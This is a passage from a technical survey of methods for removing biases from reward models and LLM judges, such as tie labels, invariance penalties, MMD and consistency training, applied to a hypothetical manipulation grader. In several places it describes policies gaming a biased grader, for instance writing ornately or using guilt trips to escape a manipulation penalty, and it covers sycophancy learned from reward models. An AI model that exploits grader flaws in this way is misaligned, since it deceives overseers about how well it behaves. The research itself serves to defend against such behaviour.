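| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

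Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance. For flattery and lists, the models moved further from human judgement, though these changes could be noise. Bharadwaj and colleagues regard them as overcorrection. Before the extra training, these reward models already chose flattering answers less often than people did, and lists about as often, and the training lowered both rates.

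The labels make overcorrection likely. Each new pair is correctly ordered, because the altered answer had already lost before the list was added. But lists appear only in the losing answers of these pairs, so a model can fit them by marking down every list. The labels only rank the two answers, so they don't keep the model from penalising lists past the point where people are indifferent. The method is safest for a feature that makes answers worse, as vagueness usually does. It is likely to overcorrect when people are indifferent to the feature or like it, or when the model had little bias to begin with.

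This training can also correct too little. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the models' preference for jargon from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. Their preference for longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above the human rate of 33.7%. The label gives only the direction of the correction, so its size depends on incidental choices such as the number of pairs and the length of training.

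With a target between 0 and 1, the model would stop widening the gap at a finite value. If 60% of people prefer the list, setting p = 0.6 makes the loss lowest at a gap of 0.41, where the model also picks the list 60% of the time. Setting the target this way requires human votes on a pair that differs only in the list. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected such pairs and votes for testing, but not for training.

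### Judges that reason before they choose

Many LLM judges write out their reasoning and then give a verdict, without producing a raw score that training could adjust directly. Developers can instead train them by reinforcement learning. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* to counter 12 biases, including those towards confident wording, emotional tone, citations and whichever answer comes first.

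For biases that depend on the wording of an answer, GPT-4o wrote extra losing answers that looked plausible, contained subtle errors and prominently displayed the cue for the bias. For other biases, the team changed the setting, for example by reversing the order of the answers or adding a claim that most people preferred the wrong one. GPT-4o then checked that the original winner was still better, which removed 11.9% of the new examples.

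The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, first learned from a few examples of GPT-4o's reasoning. It then wrote four judgements of each pair and received a reward of 1 for each correct verdict, with a deduction for bad formatting. Training updates made the judgements that scored higher than the others for the same pair more likely.

Zhou and colleagues measured how often an added cue turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Training with biased examples cut this rate from 26.9% to 10.8%, while the same training without them cut it only to 20.7%. For judges that output a score, adding the examples cut the rate from 33.3% to 14.4% with an ordinary ranking loss, and a loss that compared the winner with all the losing answers at once brought it down to 12.2%. The biased examples slightly reduced general ability. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, the reasoning judge scored 49.7% with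 them in its training and 53.4% without them.

These judges may have overcorrected. Before training, the reasoning judge was right on 71.8% of the original pairs and 61.4% of the altered ones, as expected if the cues misled it. After training, it was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the altered ones, whereas a judge that ignored the cues should do about equally well on both. Most of the alterations put the cue on the worse answer, so a judge that had learned to penalise answers with the cue would do better on the altered pairs. The altered pairs may also have been clearer, because a stronger model had removed many on which it disagreed with the human label. The rate of overturned verdicts doesn't show whether the judge overcorrected, because a judge that always penalised the cue would also do well on that measure.

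*FairJudge*, by Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), trains a judge in three stages. The first trains it to follow written criteria. The second changes the order, length or format of answers and trains the judge to favour a stronger model's verdict over a biased one. The third adds another kind of consistency, using reinforcement learning to reward the judge when its scores for single answers agree with its comparisons between them. Agreement with human labels on one test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%, but it still reached 75.7% without the second stage, which targets bias. Yang and colleagues do not report how much each bias shrank, so these results are weak evidence that the method reduces bias.

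The last stage matters for manipulation penalties because developers may train a grader on comparisons and then have it score one text at a time. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the trained judge's single scores agreed with its comparisons 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6% for the untrained model. The test set came from the same pipeline as the training data, so agreement may be lower on other data. Training may therefore close a gap in the grader's comparisons but leave it in the scores that the penalty uses.

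### A recipe for a manipulation grader

None of these teams trained a manipulation grader, so applying their methods to one is an extrapolation. The loss can stay the same if a higher score now means a more manipulative text. The three kinds of pair would take these labels:

| Pair | Label | Intended effect | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style-swapped | Tie | The score ignores harmless wording | The rewrite adds an emotional appeal |
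| Conclusion-swapped | Tie | The score ignores the side taken | One side has weaker support |
| Contrast | Manipulative version scores higher | The score responds to the tactic | A harmless cue always accompanies the tactic |

In the bus example, the slope of the loss would be 0.18 for the plain arguments for and against, 0.13 for the plain and ornate arguments, and 0.06 for the false deadline. Training would at first mostly reduce the two biases, because the grader already detects the false deadline. The contrast pairs should still stay in the data, because ties alone would not preserve the grader's ability to detect it.

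Crome's irrelevant questions would not work for a manipulation grader. Changing the question can make a helpful answer as useless as an unhelpful one, but an argument with a false deadline is manipulative whatever the question. Labelling it a tie with an honest argument would train the grader to overlook the deadline. One substitute is to pair honest arguments on different subjects, such as a plain case for electric buses and an ornate case for longer library hours. Both should score low for manipulation, and neither needs rewriting, though people would still need to check that both are honest.

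Developers also need to avoid the pattern in Bharadwaj and colleagues' data, where the added feature appeared only in losing answers. The grader could learn to penalise ornate prose if the manipulative texts in the contrast pairs were always ornate, or to trust it if they were always plain. In the second case, a policy could lower its penalty by writing ornately.

Using all eight bus arguments, one for each combination of style, side and deadline, prevents both. They form 28 pairs. In 16 of these, only one text has the manipulative deadline, so that text should score higher. The other 12 are ties. Among the 16, the manipulative text is the only ornate one in four pairs and the only plain one in another four, so style does not predict which text should score higher. The same is true of side.

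Crome and RRM both filter the added pairs, keeping only those where an ordinary reward model's probability misses the target by more than 0.2. In the bus example, the probability misses by 0.18 for the plain arguments for and against replacement, and by 0.13 for the plain and ornate arguments for replacement, so the filter would discard both pairs. It would keep a pair that combined the two biases, such as ornate opposition and plain support, where the miss is 0.27. A policy can still exploit a small bias that always points the same way, so a lower threshold for ties seems sensible.

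Conclusion-swapped pairs have the least evidence behind them. These teams varied the quality, style and setting of answers, but none built matched cases for opposite conclusions and labelled them equal. These pairs also take the most work to make, because people have to check the support for each side. Style-swapped pairs have closer precedents, and experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that 500 to 1,000 examples per cue can be enough to change a reward model's scores. Even for style-swapped pairs, a tie is not always the right label. If 60% of readers found the ornate version more manipulative, a target of 0.6 would preserve that difference, while a tie label would train the grader to ignore it.

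## Penalising the grader for scoring paired arguments differently

A tie label closes a score gap indirectly, by setting the target at an even chance that either text wins. Developers can also put the gap itself into the training loss:

L = L₀ + λ Σ d²

L₀ is the ordinary loss on labelled comparisons, and d is the gap between the raw scores of the two texts in a swapped pair. The sum runs over the swapped pairs, and λ weights this sum. This λ is separate from the one that weights the manipulation penalty in the policy's reward. Researchers call this method invariance regularisation, which means adding a term that grows when the score depends on a feature it should ignore.

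### How a tie label compares

With a target of 0.5, the Bradley-Terry loss for a pair simplifies to

log(2 cosh(d/2)) ≈ log 2 + d²/8,

where cosh(x) is the average of e^x and e^(−x). The constant log 2 has no effect on training. For small gaps, then, the tie labels that Srivastava and colleagues used in Crome act like a squared penalty with λ = 1/8. The plain arguments for and against electric buses had a raw gap of 0.77, which adds 0.072 to the exact loss and 0.074 to the approximation.

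The tie loss and the squared penalty differ for large gaps, because the slope of the tie loss never exceeds 0.5, while the slope of the squared penalty, 2λd, keeps growing with the gap d. The false deadline raised the raw score by 2.77. If a tester mistook it for a change of style, the slope at that gap would be 0.44 for the tie loss and 0.69 for the squared penalty. The squared penalty therefore gives mislabelled pairs with large gaps more influence, which is a reason to check the pairs carefully before using it.

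An early version of the penalty used the absolute gap between scores, so its slope is the same for small and large gaps. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, applied it to a toxicity classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They swapped the identity terms in comments and penalised the difference in raw scores. They noted that some swaps should change the score, since "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not. In one variant they therefore applied the penalty only to comments that people had labelled non-toxic, where they expected fewer such cases. Developers of a manipulation grader could likewise penalise gaps only between honest arguments, but the grader might then stay biased in how it scores manipulative ones.

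### Small and large penalties

Suppose the grader learned its bias from annotators who picked the plain argument against the bus plan as the more manipulative one 68% of the time. The labels pull the raw gap, d, towards 0.77, and the penalty, with weight λ, pulls it towards zero. With one labelled comparison for each swapped pair, the gap settles where σ(d) − 0.68 + 2λd = 0.

| λ | Remaining raw gap | How often the grader picks the argument against |
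|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 68% |
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 52% |

A tie label with the same weight as the ordinary label would leave a gap of 0.37. A large λ leaves the smallest gap in these figures, but the penalty does not measure whether the grader can still detect manipulation. A grader that gives every text the same score has no gaps, so it minimises the penalty.

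Contrast pairs, or ordinary labels that distinguish manipulative from honest texts, raise the loss for that solution. The next table shows how the loss adds up across three of the bus pairs. Two are swaps, one of side (raw gap 0.77) and one of style (raw gap 0.54). The third is the contrast pair with the false deadline.

| Grader | Loss at λ = 0.1 | Loss at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The biased grader from the example | 0.15 | 0.94 |
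| Same score for every text | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| No swap gaps, still detects the deadline | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The fair grader that detects the deadline has the lowest loss at either weight. But when λ is above about 0.7, the useless grader has a lower loss than the biased one, even with the contrast pair in the data. If the network can't easily separate ornate style from emotional pressure, training with a large λ may shrink its response to both. Developers should therefore measure the gaps on contrast pairs at each value of λ they try.

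Something similar happened with reward models. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict human ratings of answers, adding a penalty to its loss of ten times the squared gap between its scores for each answer and for a paraphrase. They trained another model without the penalty, using the same paraphrases as extra examples with the original ratings. They compared the models' accuracy on RewardBench (the original texts) and reWordBench (the changed ones).

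| Questions | Training | Accuracy on original texts (%) | Accuracy on changed texts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Ordinary | 93.6 | 78.3 |
| Chat | Extra paraphrases | 93.0 | 80.8 |
| Chat | Gap penalty | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Safety | Ordinary | 84.6 | 75.3 |
| Safety | Extra paraphrases | 79.8 | 72.6 |
| Safety | Gap penalty | 78.9 | 73.1 |

On chat questions, the penalty roughly halved the accuracy lost when the text changed, and it helped more than the extra examples did. On safety questions, the penalised model also lost less accuracy, but only because it started lower, and it was less accurate than the ordinary model on both versions of the text. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data contained no explicit safety examples. A manipulation grader trained on too few examples of manipulation could fail in the same way, and anyone measuring only score gaps would mistake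 the failure for an improvement.

### The formal definition

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the property that these penalties aim for. Let Z be a feature that should not matter, such as the style of an argument, and let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A scoring function f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

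f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, except perhaps on a set of cases with probability zero.

In the bus example, X(plain) and X(ornate) are the two members of a style-swapped pair, and the definition requires a gap of zero for every possible pair of this kind. Closing the gaps in a training set establishes this only for the texts in that set. When the pair differs in the side taken instead of the style, it is less clear what X(z′) should be, because the two sides need different evidence. "Everything else" therefore cannot stay the same, and the tester has to decide which differences to allow.

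### What ordinary data can reveal

Most arguments exist in only one version, so Veitch and colleagues asked what an invariant function would look like in ordinary data, where each text has a label Y and a recorded value of Z but no written counterpart. They found that the function's scores must be statistically independent of Z, either overall or among texts with the same label, depending on how the data were generated.

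Suppose developers commission 100 arguments for the bus plan and 100 against, and ask for 20 of the supporting arguments and 60 of the opposing ones to be manipulative. A perfect grader gives every manipulative text 0.80 and every honest text 0.20. Its average score is 0.32 for the supporting arguments and 0.56 for the opposing ones, even though the side doesn't affect any individual score. Penalising the difference between these averages would push the grader to score honest supporting arguments higher or manipulative opposing ones lower. Because the writers produced each text to fit a label, the penalty should compare the two sides only among texts with the same label. This condition is written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, which means that the score f(X) is independent of the side Z given the label Y.

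Now suppose developers collect existing arguments from two forums and ask each forum's readers to label them. Here the text influences the label. If one forum has both more opponents of the plan and more suspicious readers, the side and the label will be associated because both depend on the forum. An invariant grader's scores then have the same distribution on both sides overall, f(X) ⊥ Z. Comparing texts with the same label would be a mistake, because suspicious readers label more of the honest texts "manipulative".

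Filtering can also create an association between side and label, for example if an archive kept mostly manipulative arguments from one side and mostly honest ones from the other. If the filter alone created the association, the comparison within labels applies again, even though the text influenced the label.

The theory assumes that the parts of the text unaffected by Z are also unrelated to Z in the data. In the forum example, the method therefore works only if both sides use manipulative tactics equally often. If one side's campaign is more manipulative, forcing the overall score distributions to match would hide that difference.

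Veitch and colleagues tested the two conditions with BERT, a small language model, trained to classify texts. In one experiment they altered the words "the" and "a" in product reviews so that the altered forms were associated with the star rating. Penalising differences within each label reduced the share of predictions that flipped when they swapped the forms to 1.4%. Penalising overall differences reduced it to 2.8% at best and made the classifier much less accurate. In another experiment, where the product category influenced the text, the overall penalty made the classifier more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it had been with no penalty. On a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, too strong a penalty produced the constant solution, a classifier that gave the same answer for every input.

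### Why independence is not enough

A grader can satisfy independence without satisfying counterfactual invariance, because independence compares groups of texts, and opposite errors on individual texts can cancel. For example, a grader might mark ornate arguments as manipulative when they are about transport, and plain arguments as manipulative when they are about libraries. If the data contain equal numbers of each combination of style and topic, ornate and plain texts receive the same distribution of scores, even though rewriting any text in the other style would reverse its verdict.

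Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use a similar construction with coin flips, and prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often a swap would change the result. Testing for independence can therefore reveal that a grader is not invariant, but passing the test does not guarantee invariance. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and add that unrecorded common causes or values of Z missing from the data can also make the test's results misleading. They note that training on true pairs avoids the problem, though such pairs are often hard to obtain for text.

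Fawkes and Evans also found that if Z influences every variable the function can use, then in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant functions are constant. This could apply to conclusion-swapped pairs, because changing the side changes the claims, the evidence and much of the vocabulary. A grader can be both fair and useful only if something relevant stays fixed when the side changes, such as whether the argument contains a false deadline.

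### Measuring the distance between two sets of scores

To penalise departures from independence, developers need to measure how far apart two distributions of scores are. Comparing averages would miss the difference if a grader gave every plain text a raw score of 0, but gave half the ornate texts −1 and the other half +1, because both averages are zero.

A common choice is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define as the largest difference between the two groups' averages that any function from a restricted family can produce. The restriction matters because otherwise one could inflate the difference just by multiplying the function by a large number. In practice nobody has to search for the function. With a kernel k, which measures how similar two scores are, the squared distance is

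MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

where a and a′ are random scores from one group, b and b′ are random scores from the other, and E is the average. The formula adds the average similarity inside each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups.

With the Gaussian kernel k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), the average similarity in the example is 1 within the plain texts, 0.57 within the ornate texts and 0.61 between the two groups, so MMD² is about 0.35. A linear kernel, k(a, b) = ab, would give zero because it compares only the averages. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) explains that MMD with a Gaussian kernel is zero only when the distributions are identical.

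### Causal reward modelling

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, used MMD to train reward models without any true pairs. They sorted answers into bins by a feature that should not matter, such as length, and penalised the distance between the score distributions of every two bins:

L = L₀ + λ Σ MMD(bin m, bin m′).

Their unconditional version compares all the answers in each bin, while their conditional version does this separately for the answers people chose and those they rejected. They then trained Llama-3 8B policies with each reward model.

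Their test of sycophancy used questions in which the user suggests the correct answer but expresses doubt. They put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen answer in 80% of cases and of the rejected answer in the other 20%, then sampled 50 answers to each test question from the trained policy. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of the questions. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.64% and the conditional one to 19.78%. A question did not count if even one of its 50 answers lacked the phrase, so the policies may still have flattered users often.

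The conditional penalty's advantage fits the theory of Veitch and colleagues. The label determined which answers got the phrase, and most of those answers were correct, so a perfect reward model would score them higher on average. The unconditional penalty would count that difference against the model, just as an overall comparison would count against the perfect grader of the commissioned bus arguments. Wang and colleagues derive only the unconditional version from their causal diagram and add the conditional one for practical reasons.

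Another experiment used reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon. In the training data, every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food, which could lead a model to treat any mention of food as praise. The table averages the results over three concepts for each site. Bias measures how strongly the model favours one label when the concept appears, and accuracy is measured only on reviews that mention the concept.

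| Reviews | Measure | Ordinary | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Bias | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Yelp | Accuracy (%) | 70.1 | 97.7 | 98.6 |
| IMDB | Bias | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| IMDB | Accuracy (%) | 73.9 | 88.0 | 57.6 |
| Amazon | Bias | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Amazon | Accuracy (%) | 67.0 | 65.3 | 82.4 |

Both penalties reduced bias on every site. On IMDB, though, the conditional penalty lowered accuracy to 57.6% on a choice between two labels. A model that is nearly guessing can't show much bias, so the low bias figure there is poor evidence of fairness. The unconditional penalty removed less bias on IMDB but made the model more accurate.

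To measure discrimination by age, race and gender, Wang and colleagues grouped people into 60 demographic bins and estimated how much each attribute affected the policy's decisions. The average effect fell from 0.121 with the ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. However, the conditional penalty increased two of the effects. The effect of gender rose from 0.181 to 0.264 when only a name suggested it. When the question stated all three attributes, the effect of age rose from 0.007 to 0.018, as it also did with the unconditional penalty.

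Wang and colleagues also trained 60 policies with penalties on length, varying the number of bins and the strength of the penalty, and compared them with 56 policies trained on an ordinary reward model, most with a simple deduction for length. Policies trained with the penalised reward models generally did better when compared with the starting model. Stronger penalties also led the reward models to rank shorter answers higher, which Wang and colleagues interpret as less bias, though a very strong penalty could in principle create a bias towards short answers.

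Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that the MMD penalty may erase score differences between answers that do differ. They incorrectly describe the penalty as matching chosen answers with rejected ones, when it compares answers binned by the irrelevant feature. Their objection still applies when answers in one bin are better on average, as in the sycophancy data.

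### Giving suspicious examples less weight

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also edits answers and measures the score gap, but uses it to decide how much each training example counts. For each labelled comparison, simple rules produce one or more edited versions of the chosen answer, for example by removing headings and bullet points, cutting repetition or replacing confident phrases with neutral ones. The reward model scores the original and the edited versions. The example's sensitivity s is the average change in the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one, plus an extra amount for each edit that makes the chosen answer score below the rejected one. Since the rejected answer stays the same, the change in the lead equals the score gap between the original and the edited answer.

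The example then receives the weight

w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

If a formatted answer leads by 1.2 and its plain version by 0.8, the sensitivity is 0.4 and the example keeps 60% of its weight. No example keeps less than 10%. The method doesn't apply these weights during the first 5% of training. After that, it recalculates them at each step because the scores change during training.

Accuracy on the hard questions of RM-Bench, a test of reward models, rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Guessing would score 50%, so the method only brought the smaller model up to chance. Accuracy on easy questions hardly changed. When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights only once, before training, accuracy on hard questions fell to 38.5%, below the model with no reweighting. Scoring the edited answers increased the computation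 needed for training by about 12 to 13%.

They also tried training on the edited answers directly, labelling each one as better than the rejected answer. This lowered the average over three benchmarks from 74.9 to 74.4 with a small weight and to 73.8 with a larger one. These ordered pairs did not train the model to score the original and edited answers equally, so the result is not evidence against tie labels.

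If DynaCF were used for a manipulation grader, it could give less weight to examples that teach the grader what manipulation looks like. Suppose the manipulative text in a labelled comparison relies on flattery or a guilt trip, and the rule that neutralises tone removes it. The score should then fall sharply, but DynaCF would treat the fall as a sign of bias and reduce the example's weight. The checks on the edits would not prevent this, because for ordinary text they require only that 55% of the words or word fragments overlap.

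### What each method needs and what it leaves open

Two other penalties require a measurement of the unwanted feature but not pairs that differ only in that feature. Li and colleagues train a helper network to predict the feature from the reward model's internal representation, and train the reward model to make that prediction harder. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) penalises, among other things, the correlation between the reward and several features at once. The method can measure these features using simple counts or a language model.

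| Method | What developers must know in advance | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gap on swapped pairs | Pairs that deserve equal scores | Texts and cues outside the pairs; a constant score, unless labels prevent it |
| MMD between bins | The feature's value for every text, and how the data arose | Gaps in individual pairs that cancel across the group |
| Helper network (Li and colleagues) | The feature's value for every comparison | Features nobody has labelled |
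| Correlation penalty (Ye and colleagues) | A way to measure each feature | Non-linear effects that the correlation misses |
| DynaCF | Edits that remove a cue and nothing else | Any remaining gap, since it only changes the weights |

For style, the direct penalty seems the best place to start, because language models can easily write the pairs and people can check them. For the side taken, matched pairs are hard to produce, but recording which side an argument takes is easy. Developers could apply an MMD penalty to a large collection of arguments and keep a smaller set of matched pairs to catch errors that cancel out. If writers produced the texts to order, the penalty could be applied separately within the manipulative and honest groups. None of these studies tested that combination, or any of these penalties, on a manipulation grader.

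All five methods also require developers to name the unwanted feature, or at least write edits that change it. A penalty on style and side does not directly limit how the grader responds to confidence or length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that suppressing one such cue can push a policy towards other cues that correlate with it.

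## Whether the training carries over to cues that were never paired

The benefit of training can carry over in three ways. It can carry over to new topics, so that a grader trained on arguments about electric buses also gives equal scores to plain and ornate arguments about library hours. It can carry over to new wordings of a cue, such as ornate text that sounds like a sermon when the ornate texts in training all sounded like civic speeches. It can also carry over to new cues, such as confidence or length, that no training pair varied. Developers most need the transfer to new cues, because they cannot write pairs for a cue they have not thought of, and a policy under optimisation may still find it.

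Some direct evidence from graders suggests that the training carries over to new topics and wordings. Zhou and colleagues trained judges on biased answers that GPT-4o wrote for questions from one public dataset, then tested them on biased answers written mostly by Gemini 2.0 Flash for questions from another. The topics and wordings changed, but the kinds of bias did not. An added cue overturned 31.2% of the correct verdicts of a judge built on Llama-3.1-8B after ordinary training, compared with 9.3% after training with the biased examples and a different loss.

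The same experiments hint at how well training carries over to new cues. Zhou and colleagues also trained judges on OffsetBias, an older dataset that does not target particular biases. Its losing answers look attractive but contain serious errors. For a judge built on Qwen2.5-7B, this training lowered the share of overturned verdicts only from 33.3% to 29.6%. Training with the same kind of loss on examples written for the tested biases more than halved the share. Some OffsetBias answers probably contain cues that were also in the test, so the transfer to truly new cues may have been even smaller. The reward model Crome did better than its rivals on most kinds of change it had not trained on, but these changes were mainly harmless edits such as typos.

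### How editing one feature can hide another

Researchers first studied this problem in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers had edited examples just enough to change the correct answer, in the hope that models would learn what determines it. The models studied were small and are now mostly of historical interest, but the results explain why transfer can fail.

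In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained one model on 8,300 original and edited examples and another on 8,300 ordinary ones. The two did about equally well on sentences from other sources. The edited data contained only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary data, since an edited sentence mostly repeats its original. When the test added the empty phrase "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, the first model did worse than both the second and a model trained on just the 1,700 originals.

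Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose the premise is that a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis that the two children are eating something follows from it, but an editor can reverse the answer by changing its verb from "eating" to "drinking". Only the verb differs between the two versions, so a simple model trained on them learns to rely on the verb alone. It then fails on a hypothesis about three children, where the number matters.

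Joshi and He work this out for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose two features determine the label, a third only happens to accompany it, and editors change just one of the two real features to reverse the label. The unedited real feature then points to the correct label in the original examples and the wrong one in the edited copies, so its correlation with the label over the combined data is zero. The best-fitting model therefore gives it a weight of zero, as it does for the accidental feature. Joshi and He prove that such a model can make larger errors than one trained without edited data, if the edited feature carries too little of the real signal.

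A manipulation grader could fail to learn a tactic in a similar way. Suppose every contrast pair adds or removes a false deadline, and the manipulative texts in the ordinary data contain both a false deadline and a guilt trip. Once the contrast pairs have taught the grader to add 3 to the raw score for a deadline, it ranks the ordinary comparisons correctly, and the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss on those comparisons falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The ordinary comparisons then teach the grader little about guilt trips, even though the contrast pairs do not push down the score for them. A policy could stop using false deadlines and still manipulate people with guilt trips, which the grader would largely miss.

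To test the idea on real sentences, Joshi and He sorted the edits by type. They trained each model on 700 originals and 700 copies with one type of edit, and compared these models with one trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. The table shows percent accuracy on test examples with the same type of edit, and the average over five other types.

| Edit in the training data | Same edit, ordinary training | Same edit, edited data | Other edits, ordinary training | Other edits, edited data |
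|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a few words | 75.2 | 79.7 | 72.2 | 67.5 |
| Inserting words | 74.9 | 79.3 | 72.3 | 65.9 |
| Replacing a phrase | 76.8 | 75.3 | 71.9 | 72.3 |

Two of the three models improved on the edit they had trained on and got worse, on average, on the others. The largest loss was on negation, where training on insertions lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 55.0%. Training on replaced phrases left the average for the other edits almost unchanged, but accuracy fell from 74.4% to 71.3% on changed quantities and from 69.3% to 66.8% on negation. Joshi and He think this training transferred better because replacing a phrase covers other types of edit, such as replacing a word.

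The pattern was weaker for yes-or-no questions about a passage, where training on replaced words helped with all four other types of edit, by between 2 and 12 percentage points. Training on negation helped with negation but slightly hurt accuracy on replaced words and phrases. When Joshi and He mixed more types of edit into the sentence data without increasing its size, accuracy on text from other sources rose. This suggests that a developer limited to 1,000 contrast pairs should spread them over many tactics.

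Editing can also strengthen an existing bias. In the original examples, contradictions were already the most common class among hypotheses with a negation word such as "not", and their share was even higher in the edited data. On the test with "and false is not true", accuracy was 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on ordinary data.

All these edits changed the correct answer, as a contrast pair does. Because style-swapped pairs leave it unchanged, the risk with them is instead that the grader will come to rely on another harmless feature.

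### Removing one shortcut at a time

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest early example of this, using an image dataset in which a model must classify cars as urban (such as sedans) or country (such as trucks). The background matched the type of car in 95% of the training images, and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matched it in 95%. A model can therefore do well in training by relying on either the background or the object and ignoring the car.

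They tried four methods of removing such shortcuts. All four need labels for the unwanted feature in each image. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost with one of them, DI, when the background or the object did not match the car.

| Features labelled | Loss when the background mismatches | Loss when the object mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 15.3 | 11.2 |
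| Background only | None (gained 2.2) | 27.0 |
| Object only | 36.1 | None (gained 2.8) |
| Both | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Removing the model's reliance on the background more than doubled its reliance on the object, and vice versa. The other three methods had the same effect to different degrees. With labels for both features, all four methods reduced both losses, but overall accuracy also fell (for DI, from 97.6% to 89.0%).

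The same could happen inside a manipulation grader if its human labels are biased. Suppose annotators tend to call arguments manipulative when they are both ornate and confident, and the two features nearly always occur together in the data. Fitting the labels requires a raw gap of 0.8 between arguments with both features and arguments with neither, and the grader produces it by adding 0.4 for ornate style and 0.4 for confidence. Developers then add style-swapped pairs, which push the 0.4 for style down to zero. Fitting the biased labels still requires a gap of 0.8, so the effect of confidence rises from 0.4 towards 0.8. The grader now does very well on a style audit, but it gives an honest, plain and confident argument a higher manipulation score than before. Adding pairs that vary confidence would prevent this.

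### Training a model to ignore a cue in its instructions

Most of the recent evidence on new cues comes from models that answer questions, not from graders. In these experiments, the cue is usually a remark in the prompt, such as a user's guess at the answer, whereas a manipulation grader has to ignore features of the text it is scoring. Applying the results to graders is therefore an extrapolation.

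The basic method is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without any cue. The researchers then add a cue to the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and train the model to give its original answer anyway. If y is the original answer and x is the question with the cue, the loss is

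L = −Σ log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to y. Nobody needs to know the correct answer. The cue pointed to a randomly chosen option, so it was sometimes right, and the model could not fit the data by always doing the opposite of what the user suggested. This avoids the overcorrection that is likely when a cue appears only in losing answers.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, a 2023 OpenAI model, on only one cue (a user's suggestion) and tested it on nine. For most cues, the table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of two answers, it shows how often the model changed its choice. The control model received the same amount of training on its own answers to questions without cues.

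| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Wrongly answered example in the prompt | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square beside an option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Examples where a bet's outcome matched its wisdom | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Wrong answer already given in the model's name | 33 | 32 | 25 |
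| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two answers to be compared | 51 | 48 | 49 |

The test questions came from different datasets than the training questions, so the fall from 23 to 3 shows strong transfer to new topics. The average for the eight untrained cues fell from 43 to 27. The control lowered it to 38, so about a third of that improvement did not depend on the cue. Chua and colleagues found no obvious pattern to which cues improved most.

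The training also used 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion. The average for untrained cues fell by 37% with all 64 paraphrases and by 20% with only one version. Varying the wording of a cue therefore seems to help with other cues, and it takes little effort. In style-swapped pairs, developers could use sermons, advertisements and Victorian letters alongside civic speeches.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to graders because it is the only task in which the model acted as a judge, choosing the better of two answers. It is also the least encouraging, since BCT did no better than the control. Chua and colleagues suggest that this bias is harder to remove because the prompt contains no biasing text that the model could learn to skip. An ornate style has the same problem, since it runs through the whole argument instead of being a separate sentence.

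### Matching rates instead of whole answers

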